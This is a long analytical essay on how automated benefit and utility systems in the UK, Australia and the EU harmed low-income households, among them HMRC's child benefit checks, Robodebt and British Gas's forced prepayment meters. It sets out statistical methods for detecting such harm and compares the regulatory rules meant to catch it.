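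*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated that 90 per cent of the bail judges it studied made worse predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better, so some people can improve on the algorithm's predictions.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants followed advice from a discriminatory AI as often as advice from an AI designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

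Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's, so deference to machines may not be the main problem. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful.

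A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) helps explain the mixed results. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This fits Allegheny County, where staff had details from the caller that the model lacked, and HMRC's child benefit rollout, where staff had no payroll record to check against the travel data.

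Hiding the score from reviewers, as DWP does, removes one source of error. Reviewers still know that somebody thought the case worth checking, and DWP has published no measure of how often they are right. Suppose they review 1,000 flagged requests, of which 780 are honest. If they clear 95 per cent of the honest requests and reject 90 per cent of the fraudulent ones, they reject 39 honest requests and 198 fraudulent ones. About one rejection in six would be wrong, but DWP would count all 237 as successes for the model. To find such errors, DWP would need other staff, unaware of the first decision, to reinvestigate a random sample of rejections with better evidence.

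### Northern Ireland: how few cases it takes

An operator that has everyone's address can break results down by place without collecting new data. Doing this would have revealed, before the rollout, the worst problem in HMRC's child benefit checks. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*, which first reported these figures, states that the pilot flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland and that only 28 had left the country. The travel data was therefore wrong about 101 families, or 78 per cent.

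The Detail put the UK-wide error rate at 43 per cent and later at 46 per cent, which agrees with the National Audit Office's count of 1,938 wrong matches out of 4,183. The rate may have risen as more people proved they were eligible. The calculation below uses 46 per cent, which makes the gap slightly smaller.

Start by assuming that Northern Ireland is no different and each match there has a 46 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance of at least k wrong matches out of n is then:

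P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, x) × 0.46ˣ × 0.54ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed from x = k to n

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x cases from n. Suppose HMRC raises an alarm when this chance is below 5 per cent. With 15 cases, 11 or more wrong matches would occur by chance 3.1 per cent of the time, so 11 would trigger the alarm. The last column shows how often the alarm would go off if the true error rate were 78 per cent.

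| Cases examined | Wrong matches needed | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3.2% | 63% |
| 15 | 11 | 3.1% | 79% |
| 20 | 14 | 2.7% | 88% |

Fifteen to 20 cases would therefore probably have been enough to show the harm, and HMRC had 129. If Northern Ireland had been like the rest of the UK, the chance of 101 or more wrong matches among those 129 would have been less than one in a trillion. At an even pace of about three matches a week, HMRC would have had its twentieth within two months of starting the pilot, though it would then have needed time to decide the cases.

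This test is slightly too easy because it covers only the place where a problem later appeared. An official who checked all 12 nations and regions of the UK would have 12 chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5 per cent limit on false alarms by 12 corrects for this. The test then needs about 30 cases for an 81 per cent chance of detecting the gap, and the pilot had over four times that number. In a sample of 30, at least 22 cases must be wrong for the test to flag a problem.

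The payroll check cleared some people in the pilot before HMRC stopped their payments, so not all of the 101 families lost money. Across the UK, however, the check cleared only 527 of the 1,938 people for whom the travel data was wrong. Restoring it would therefore not have solved the problem in Northern Ireland.

The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* describes a data protection assessment in which officials called the severity of the harm "minimal" and expected appeals to correct mistakes. Breaking down the pilot results by region would have been a better guide, as would consulting Advice NI, an advice charity that HMRC funds. The charity told The Detail that it could have warned HMRC about Northern Ireland if it had known about the checks.

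### Results by income, and the cost to privacy

Operators rarely break down their test results by income. DWP's fairness assessment and Amsterdam's tests covered characteristics such as age, sex and nationality, largely because the law protects people on those grounds. An operator could pass all of these tests even if its mistakes fell mainly on the poorest people in each group.

Utilities usually don't know what their customers earn, so to compare poor households with others they would have to use the average income of a neighbourhood. This protects privacy but understates the gap between the two groups. Suppose a system wrongly cuts off 10 per cent of poor households and 4 per cent of others. If 60 per cent of households are poor in "poor" areas and 20 per cent are poor elsewhere, the measured rates are 7.6 per cent in poor areas and 5.2 per cent elsewhere. The measured gap is then 2.4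 percentage points, although the real gap is 6.

HMRC is in a better position because it already holds payroll records. But child benefit usually goes to one parent, and a parent with no earnings may have a well-paid partner. To measure a family's income, HMRC would have to link the partner's record too, and so use the tax data of someone who did not make the claim.

The larger risk comes from the linked file, which would show which families are poor and which the state suspects of fraud. A department looking for savings might later use it to choose whom to investigate, and people who fear that may stop claiming benefits. As a precaution, a separate statistical team could link the records once, remove the names, produce the tables and delete the file. This would limit later use, but the file could still leak before it is deleted.

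Publishing the tables adds little privacy risk if the team first adds a small amount of random noise to each count. This method, called *differential privacy*, keeps anyone from telling whether a particular person is in the data. A common version uses noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε at 1, the noise would typically change a count by one or two. The Northern Irish pilot had 101 wrong matches, compared with the 59 expected at the UK rate, so the noise would not have hidden the gap of 42. Even with ε at 0.1, which adds noise of about 14, the gap would probably have been visible.

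### How long a wrongful stop lasts

A payment or supply wrongly stopped for two days counts the same in an error rate as one stopped for two months. To measure the difference, an operator has to record when each one stopped and resumed. HMRC had no such data for child benefit, and pointed out that cases open and close on a rolling basis.

Rolling cases are a familiar problem in medical trials, where patients join at different times and some are still alive when the trial ends. The standard solution, the *Kaplan–Meier* method, multiplies the share of people still waiting at the end of each period:

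share still waiting = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

In each period, n is the number of people known to be waiting at the start and d is the number whose payments resume. Suppose 100 eligible families lose a payment and 40 get it back within two weeks (n = 100, d = 40). HMRC stopped payments to 20 of the other 60 so recently that nobody yet knows how long they will wait, so the calculation for the next two weeks excludes them. Of the remaining 40, 10 get their payments back in that period (n = 40, d = 10). The share still waiting after four weeks is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45 per cent. An official who looked only at the 50 closed cases would see that 80 per cent were resolved within two weeks, and might think the process was quick.

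HMRC's weekly counts allow a rough estimate of the average wait in the actual rollout. Adding up the enquiries open in each week from August to the week of 3 November gives a total of about 110,600 weeks. Dividing by the 24,170 enquiries opened gives an average of 4.6 weeks. Counting part-weeks as whole weeks makes this figure slightly too high, but it also leaves out the rest of the wait for about 15,000 enquiries still open in the final week. The average combines eligible and ineligible families, whose waits differed, and only dates for each case could separate them.

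Measuring how long wrongful stops last also depends on somebody recognising that they were wrong. The Dutch benefits office regarded the parents as frauds for years, so its records would have marked few stops as wrongful, however long they lasted. An early payday reduced a payment without stopping it, so a log of stops would not have recorded most of the loss.

### Pooling complaints

Individual complaints are a weak sign of trouble until somebody sorts them by cause and place and compares them with the number of people affected. If an office averages four complaints a week about one problem, chance alone will rarely take the number above 10 (the average plus three times its square root). A higher number is worth investigating, whatever caseworkers think of the individual complaints.

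HMRC took comfort from the fact that complaints about child benefit as a whole had not risen. But the rollout affected about 0.3 per cent of the 6.9 million families, so even a large rise among them could disappear in the total. The weekly calls from people under enquiry were a much better guide:

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Open enquiries | Calls, as a share of open enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
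| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 12% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 13% |

If HMRC had decided beforehand to pause once calls passed 12 per cent of open enquiries, it would have stopped after the week of 29 September, before suspending about 14,200 more payments. The National Audit Office's figure for eligible families across the whole rollout was 59 per cent. If the same share of these families were eligible, around 8,400 of them would have kept their money at least until HMRC had repaired the process. An operator can set such a limit from its pilot, although 12 per cent is easy to choose in hindsight and a rise in calls shows only that something needs checking.

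Complaints can also help explain why a problem is happening, when statistics show only where. HMRC could have seen from a regional table that Northern Ireland was different, and a parent who had flown home through Dublin could have explained the reason. BBC's *'Flawed' HMRC system stops hundreds of child benefit payments* reports that one MP was representing 14 affected families, so constituency offices had already begun to gather evidence. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that DWP once stopped routinely suspending claims flagged by its fraud-detection software after what an official called "feedback from claimants and elected representatives".

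People who complain are not typical of those a system harms, because they know whom to call, have phone credit and expect someone to listen. A household in Jharkhand that lost its ration card may have lacked all three, and some Australian electricity retailers don't know their prepaid customers' names. Operators therefore need to contact people who have not complained. Interviewing 200 randomly chosen people who had lost a payment or supply would give percentages accurate to within about 7 points, if nearly all answered. HMRC tried a version of this when it restarted the child benefit checks in March 2026, using follow-up calls and texts to find out how well families understood the process.

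## Do operators act on the evidence, and can law make them?

Testing a system protects people only if the operator acts on the results. An external review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021 identified some of the failings in how British Gas, a household energy supplier, moved customers in debt onto prepaid meters. Ofgem, the energy regulator, calls the company's response inadequate in its *Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026). The improvements did not last, and British Gas took sufficient action only after Ofgem opened an investigation in February 2023.

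A supplier can put a household on prepayment without its consent by getting a court warrant to enter the home and fit a meter, or by switching a smart meter to prepayment remotely. Even under the old rules, it could do this only if prepayment was "safe and reasonably practicable" for that household. Prepayment is unsafe for someone who depends on electric medical equipment, for example, and impracticable for someone who can't reach the meter.

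Ofgem commissioned PwC to audit 383 cases drawn at random from 202,617 over five years. In 40 of the 383 (10.4 per cent), British Gas had fitted a prepaid meter, or left the customer on one, when it was not safe and practicable. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the total number of such cases across all 202,617 was probably between 15,000 and 27,000. In 23 cases the company pursued a warrant despite signs of risk that it had not properly assessed.

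British Gas also failed in a duty to measure harm, which requires suppliers to look continuously for customers who are self-disconnecting. Smart meters could have supplied a detailed record, but Ofgem found that British Gas monitored them the same way as older meters. The company left out some customers, such as those who had recently been in touch, and intervened at most four times a year.

Ofgem describes the findings of the two early reviews only as "certain organisational performance deficiencies", so they do not prove that managers knew they were endangering people. But they gave managers good reason to check a sample of cases themselves. Publicity had more effect than the reviews. According to Reuters, The Times reported in 2023 that debt agents were installing the meters for British Gas. The company suspended forced installations at the start of February that year, long before Ofgem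 reached any conclusion.

### The British Gas settlement

In May 2026 British Gas agreed to pay £20 million into Ofgem's redress fund, compensate customers it had harmed in 2018–21 and write off up to £70 million of vulnerable customers' energy debt. It had already compensated customers from 2022–23. In Centrica's *Ofgem closes investigation of British Gas's installation of prepayment meters under warrant* (2026), the chief executive, Chris O'Shea, apologised and said "what happened should never have happened". The company has not restarted forced installations under warrant, and it no longer uses outside contractors to recover debts at people's homes.

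O'Shea also said that British Gas took rapid action when the issues "came to light in 2023". That fairly describes what the company did in 2023, but it leaves out the warnings of 2018 and 2021. Citizens Advice welcomed the settlement as a warning to other suppliers, but Centrica told investors that it expected no effect on its financial guidance for 2026.

A penalty deters a company only if breaking the rules costs more than following them. Spread over the 202,617 cases, £20 million is about £99 each, and adding the full £70 million raises that to £444. Suppose a proper check of one household costs £150 (an illustrative figure). Skipping it saves money whenever:

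chance of enforcement × penalty per case < cost of the check

With a penalty of £444, a company would save money by skipping the check if it thought the chance of enforcement was below 34 per cent. With a penalty of £99, it would save money even if enforcement were certain. The real penalty is hard to estimate because British Gas also has to pay compensation and has damaged its reputation, but it might never have collected much of the £70 million.

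### How Robodebt created debts that nobody owed

The officials who ran Australia's Robodebt scheme had a more direct warning, because government lawyers had questioned its central calculation before the scheme began. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with the totals employers had reported to the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system spread a person's yearly earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and invited the person to explain any difference from what they had declared. If they could not, the department demanded repayment.

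Suppose a woman has no work for the first half of the year and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then finds a job, leaves the benefit and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. (These figures are illustrative.) She declared everything correctly and was entitled to all the money she received. But her A$26,000 of earnings, averaged over the year, comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system assumes that she hid A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work:

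false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

With the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, the bill is A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

Income averaging produces errors for people with irregular work, but not for those who earn the same amount every fortnight. Irregular work is common among people who need benefits for part of a year. According to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, around 53 per cent of Australian casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

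Until then, officers had checked about 20,000 files a year by hand and could require employers to supply payslips. Robodebt left recipients to obtain the payslips themselves, for earnings up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. A Royal Commission later investigated the scheme, and its overview is reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). It found that officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

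### What officials knew about Robodebt

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A policy adviser warned that debts calculated in this way might be wrong. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that there is no evidence that the department passed on the legal advice at the time. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 nevertheless stated that the scheme would need a change in the law. Less than three weeks later, a draft of the Cabinet proposal stated that no change was needed and did not mention averaging.

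Officials could also have predicted from the pilots that most debts would rest on averages, because in 2015 only about 40 per cent of people made contact after receiving a letter. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those it had put through the online system.

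By then the press was reporting many false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had begun an inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry. It also found that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct and referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions are not admissible in a criminal court.

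In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. The government announced in November that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, and the Federal Court ruled against the practice later that month. SBS reports that the government had recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people. It repaid what it had collected through averaging and cancelled the remaining debts.

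Robodebt is stronger evidence than the British Gas case for the critics' view that such harm stems from the operator's purpose. The government expected the wider package of welfare checks to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Dropping averaging would have removed much of that saving, so officials had a strong reason not to ask whether the debts were real.

Klapdor's *Miscalculation* describes a related but much older practice, in which officials spread earnings across two or more benefit fortnights when a person's payslips did not line up with those fortnights. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) concerned a grocery worker in this position. The Ombudsman found in 2023 that officials had applied the law incorrectly. The department estimates that the practice could affect 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people.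 In August 2025 the government announced payments of up to A$600 each, along with legislation to give the old practice "legal clarity". Unlike an energy supplier, a government that has broken its own benefits law can ask parliament to change it.

### Ofgem's rules on forced prepayment

Ofgem could not rely on suppliers to act on warnings, so it wrote down what they must do before each forced installation. Ofgem's *PPM Guidance (Safe and Reasonably Practicable)* (2023) requires a supplier to:

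- wait until the customer owes at least £200 for that fuel and has been in debt for three months without a repayment plan
- try to contact the customer at least 10 times, by different methods and at different times of day
- visit the home at least once to look for signs of vulnerability
- have the case assessed by someone outside the debt and installation teams

Some households are completely exempt, including those with a child under two, a person aged 75 or over without support, someone with a severe or terminal illness, or someone who needs a continuous supply for health reasons. If a household has a child of five or under, or someone with another serious condition, the supplier must consider whether the household can afford to keep the meter in credit. The supplier must not install the meter if it expects the household to lose power often or for long periods and suffer significant harm.

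These rules make the operator look for a reason to stop before it acts, which Robodebt's designers failed to do. But if nobody answers the letters, the calls or the door, the supplier can go ahead after making reasonable attempts to assess the household without the customer's help. This is a large gap, because the people who don't answer may include those who are too ill or frightened to do so. Some of the protections are also temporary, since Ofgem (2025) extended the conditions on installations under warrant only until 30 June 2027.

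### What Ofgem's compliance review found

Ofgem also reviewed how other suppliers had forced customers onto prepayment. Suppliers reassessed over 150,000 accounts after independent audits of their procedures. Ofgem's *Market compliance review* (2026) reports that 1,925 customers, about 1.3 per cent, should not have had a prepaid meter. It attributes most of these cases to human error or poor quality checks, which fits the system safety researchers' view. Suppliers paid £7 million in compensation, wrote off £13 million of debt and gave £55 million in other support.

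The British Gas rate was eight times as high, but the two figures come from different methods. PwC audited British Gas for the regulator, while the other suppliers reassessed their own customers and owed about £1,000 for each unsafe installation they found. Ofgem had also moved Utilita and OVO out of the review and into formal investigations. OVO settled in June 2026 and, according to Ofgem's *OVO Energy*, will pay £7 million into the redress fund and £3.4 million to some of its customers at highest risk.

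Suppliers began restarting forced installations in January 2024, and Ofgem then checked individual cases. Suppliers reported their activity every week and sent Ofgem records for a sample of accounts, including case notes, recorded calls and body-camera footage from home visits. Footage can show things that a case note leaves out, such as a pram in the hallway. But Ofgem does not report how many of the sampled cases broke the rules, so it is hard to tell whether the new rules work better than the old ones.

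### The EU AI Act

Ofgem's rules on prepaid meters apply only in Great Britain. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is much broader. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are also high-risk.

Article 27 of the Act requires public authorities and lenders to assess how such a system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must state which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harm each could suffer and what they will do if that harm occurs. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system in use. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

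These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For systems that public authorities already use, the Act sets a deadline of August 2030.

Article 27 does not require an agency to measure results by income, even though poor people are an obvious group to consider when assessing a benefits system. The Act also leaves out most of the systems that caused harm in earlier cases. It covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. It therefore probably excludes prepaid meters, the Universal Credit formula and Robodebt's averaging. It would probably cover the Dutch benefits office's risk score, but not the all-or-nothing rule that ruined families.

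Amsterdam's Smart Check is a borderline case. The city could argue that it used the model only to choose whom to investigate, not to evaluate eligibility. If a court rejected that argument, the city could not use the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks, because it does not cover systems that profile people.

### The UK's 2025 changes

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026. Before then, an organisation generally needed a person's explicit consent, a contract or specific legal authority to make a significant decision about them entirely by computer. It can now do so more freely, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. In return, it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

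These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved. HMRC says its staff made each child benefit suspension by hand, and DWP staff review every advance its model flags, so both departments could argue that the safeguards don't apply. Universal Credit's monthly calculation is a clearer example of an automated decision. But if Danielle Johnson had asked a human to review her award, the reviewer would have had to apply the same regulation and would have reached the same figure.

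The 2025 changes do not require operators to add up the harm across cases or to stop if the total is too high. Data protection law separately requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing. In HMRC's assessment for its child benefit checks, officials called the severity of the harm "minimal". The Equality Act requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect groups such as disabled people and ethnic minorities. In Scotland and Wales, those nations' own public bodies must also consider poverty when making strategic decisions, but this duty does not cover HMRC or DWP.

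### US federal rules for high-impact AI

In the US, the main federal rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under these rules, AI counts as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights or access to government services. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for such systems. They must test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it for adverse effects, train and supervise staff, and offer people human review and a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

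This is a stronger duty to stop than the UK has, but an agency can meet it by following the required practices, even if the harm continues. The memorandum does not require agencies to break down results by income. It binds only federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance and much of the rest of the American safety net. Michigan's false fraud accusations and Indiana's refusals both came from state systems. The memorandum replaced one from March 2024, and a later administration can replace it in turn without a vote in Congress.

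| Rules | Systems covered | Must anyone measure harm to poor people? | Must the operator stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofgem on forced prepayment | Prepaid meters that suppliers impose | In part, by looking for self-disconnection | Yes, in certain homes |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | AI for benefits and credit | In part, by assessing harm to affected groups | Yes, if it endangers health, safety or rights |
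| UK 2025 changes | Decisions with no meaningful human involvement | No | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI in federal agencies | In part, by monitoring adverse effects | Yes, if required practices are missing |

Under the EU and US rules, the operator first judges for itself whether it has to stop. Robodebt shows the risk of relying on that judgment, because the department had an interest in the answer and officials misled the Ombudsman who tried to check it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and ease of use. It also recommended that departments publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and that they have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman.

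### Appeals that help one person at a time

Many people appealed against Robodebt and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous rulings by the first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected averaging, yet the scheme ran until 2019. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could carry on with everyone else's. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency send rulings with wider legal significance to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish them so that others with the same problem could use them.

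Most people never appeal, and those who do need evidence. Someone whose debt notice leaves out the calculation can't show where it went wrong. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms in 19 countries, in areas such as employment, credit, housing and benefits. He recorded whether the people affected had obtained evidence about how the system treated them. He counted a court win, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000 as a success.

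| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Explanations without evidence did little to help people challenge decisions. In four cases the organisation explained the decision in detail but gave no evidence that the person could test, and all four challenges failed.

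The gap in success rates does not show that access to evidence wins cases, because lawyers may obtain evidence more often in cases that would succeed anyway. Suppose that, with or without evidence, 95 of 100 strong cases succeed and 5 of 100 weak ones do. If lawyers obtain evidence in 95 of the strong cases and 5 of the weak ones, about 90 per cent of the cases with evidence will succeed and about 10 per cent of those without, which is almost exactly the pattern in the table. Stewart accepts that this kind of selection almost certainly explains much of the gap.

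The data have other weaknesses. Only 11 of the cases without evidence had ended, and two of the study's tables disagree slightly about how many cases failed. One researcher did all the coding. He counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and those people were more likely to win anyway. But the unresolved cases can't reverse the pattern. Even if every unresolved case with evidence failed and every one without it succeeded, the success rate would be 72 per cent with evidence and 64 per cent without.

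The case for a right to evidence therefore rests mainly on fairness, since people can't answer a claim they can't check. Stewart proposes letting people who receive an adverse decision change the facts in a test version of the system, up to 50 times, and see the results. Johnson could have entered the same wages with a payday two days later and seen her award change. For fraud models, Stewart suggests access through a licensed representative, so that fraudsters can't learn how to avoid detection. A test version wouldn't help a family with a prepaid meter, because they already know why the power went off.

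### What these duties cost

Operators object that such duties are expensive, and that other customers or taxpayers pay for them. When Ofgem wrote its rules, suppliers warned that fewer forced installations would mean more unpaid bills. Ofgem's *Involuntary Prepayment Meter (PPM)* (2023) put the likely cost at £4 to £16 per household a year, but called the estimates very uncertain. For about 28 million households, that is £112 million to £448 million a year. Ofgem still expected the benefits to outweigh the cost, because fewer vulnerable people would live in cold homes.

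The cost can also fall on the people the rules are meant to protect. If suppliers recover it by adding the same £16 to every bill, a household on £600 a month loses five times as large a share of its income as one on £3,000. Some of that money covers the bills of people who could have paid but chose not to. This is a good reason to recover the cost through taxes or from heavier users, but not to fit prepaid meters in homes where they are unsafe.

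Most suppliers also wanted a longer trial before the rules became permanent, while consumer groups wanted the rules urgently. The suppliers' position had some merit because protective rules can fail too, and a trial might have shown how many households lose protection because nobody answers the door. But a trial would also have left some vulnerable families with weaker protection while it ran.

Delay can also hurt poor people. Every Universal Credit claimant once needed an appointment before getting an advance. DWP's model helped to end that requirement, and a year of legal review would have kept it in place for another year. An operator can avoid much of this delay by starting with a few cases and measuring the results as it goes, as HMRC did when it restarted its child benefit checks at 50 a week.

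Officials could have tested averaging on a small sample, though Robodebt's defenders could have made a similar argument about speed. Manually reviewing all 866,857 possible overpayments identified from just three years would have taken 43 years at 20,000 a year. But if only one in five averaged debts had been wrong, 20 random checks against employers' payslips would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

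The British Gas audit was also small, covering 383 of 202,617 cases. If each case had taken an auditor a day, at an illustrative rate of £800, the audit would have cost about £306,000, or 1.5 per cent of what the company later paid into the redress fund. Acting on the results costs far more, because the operator may have to give up savings it has already budgeted or leave debts uncollected.
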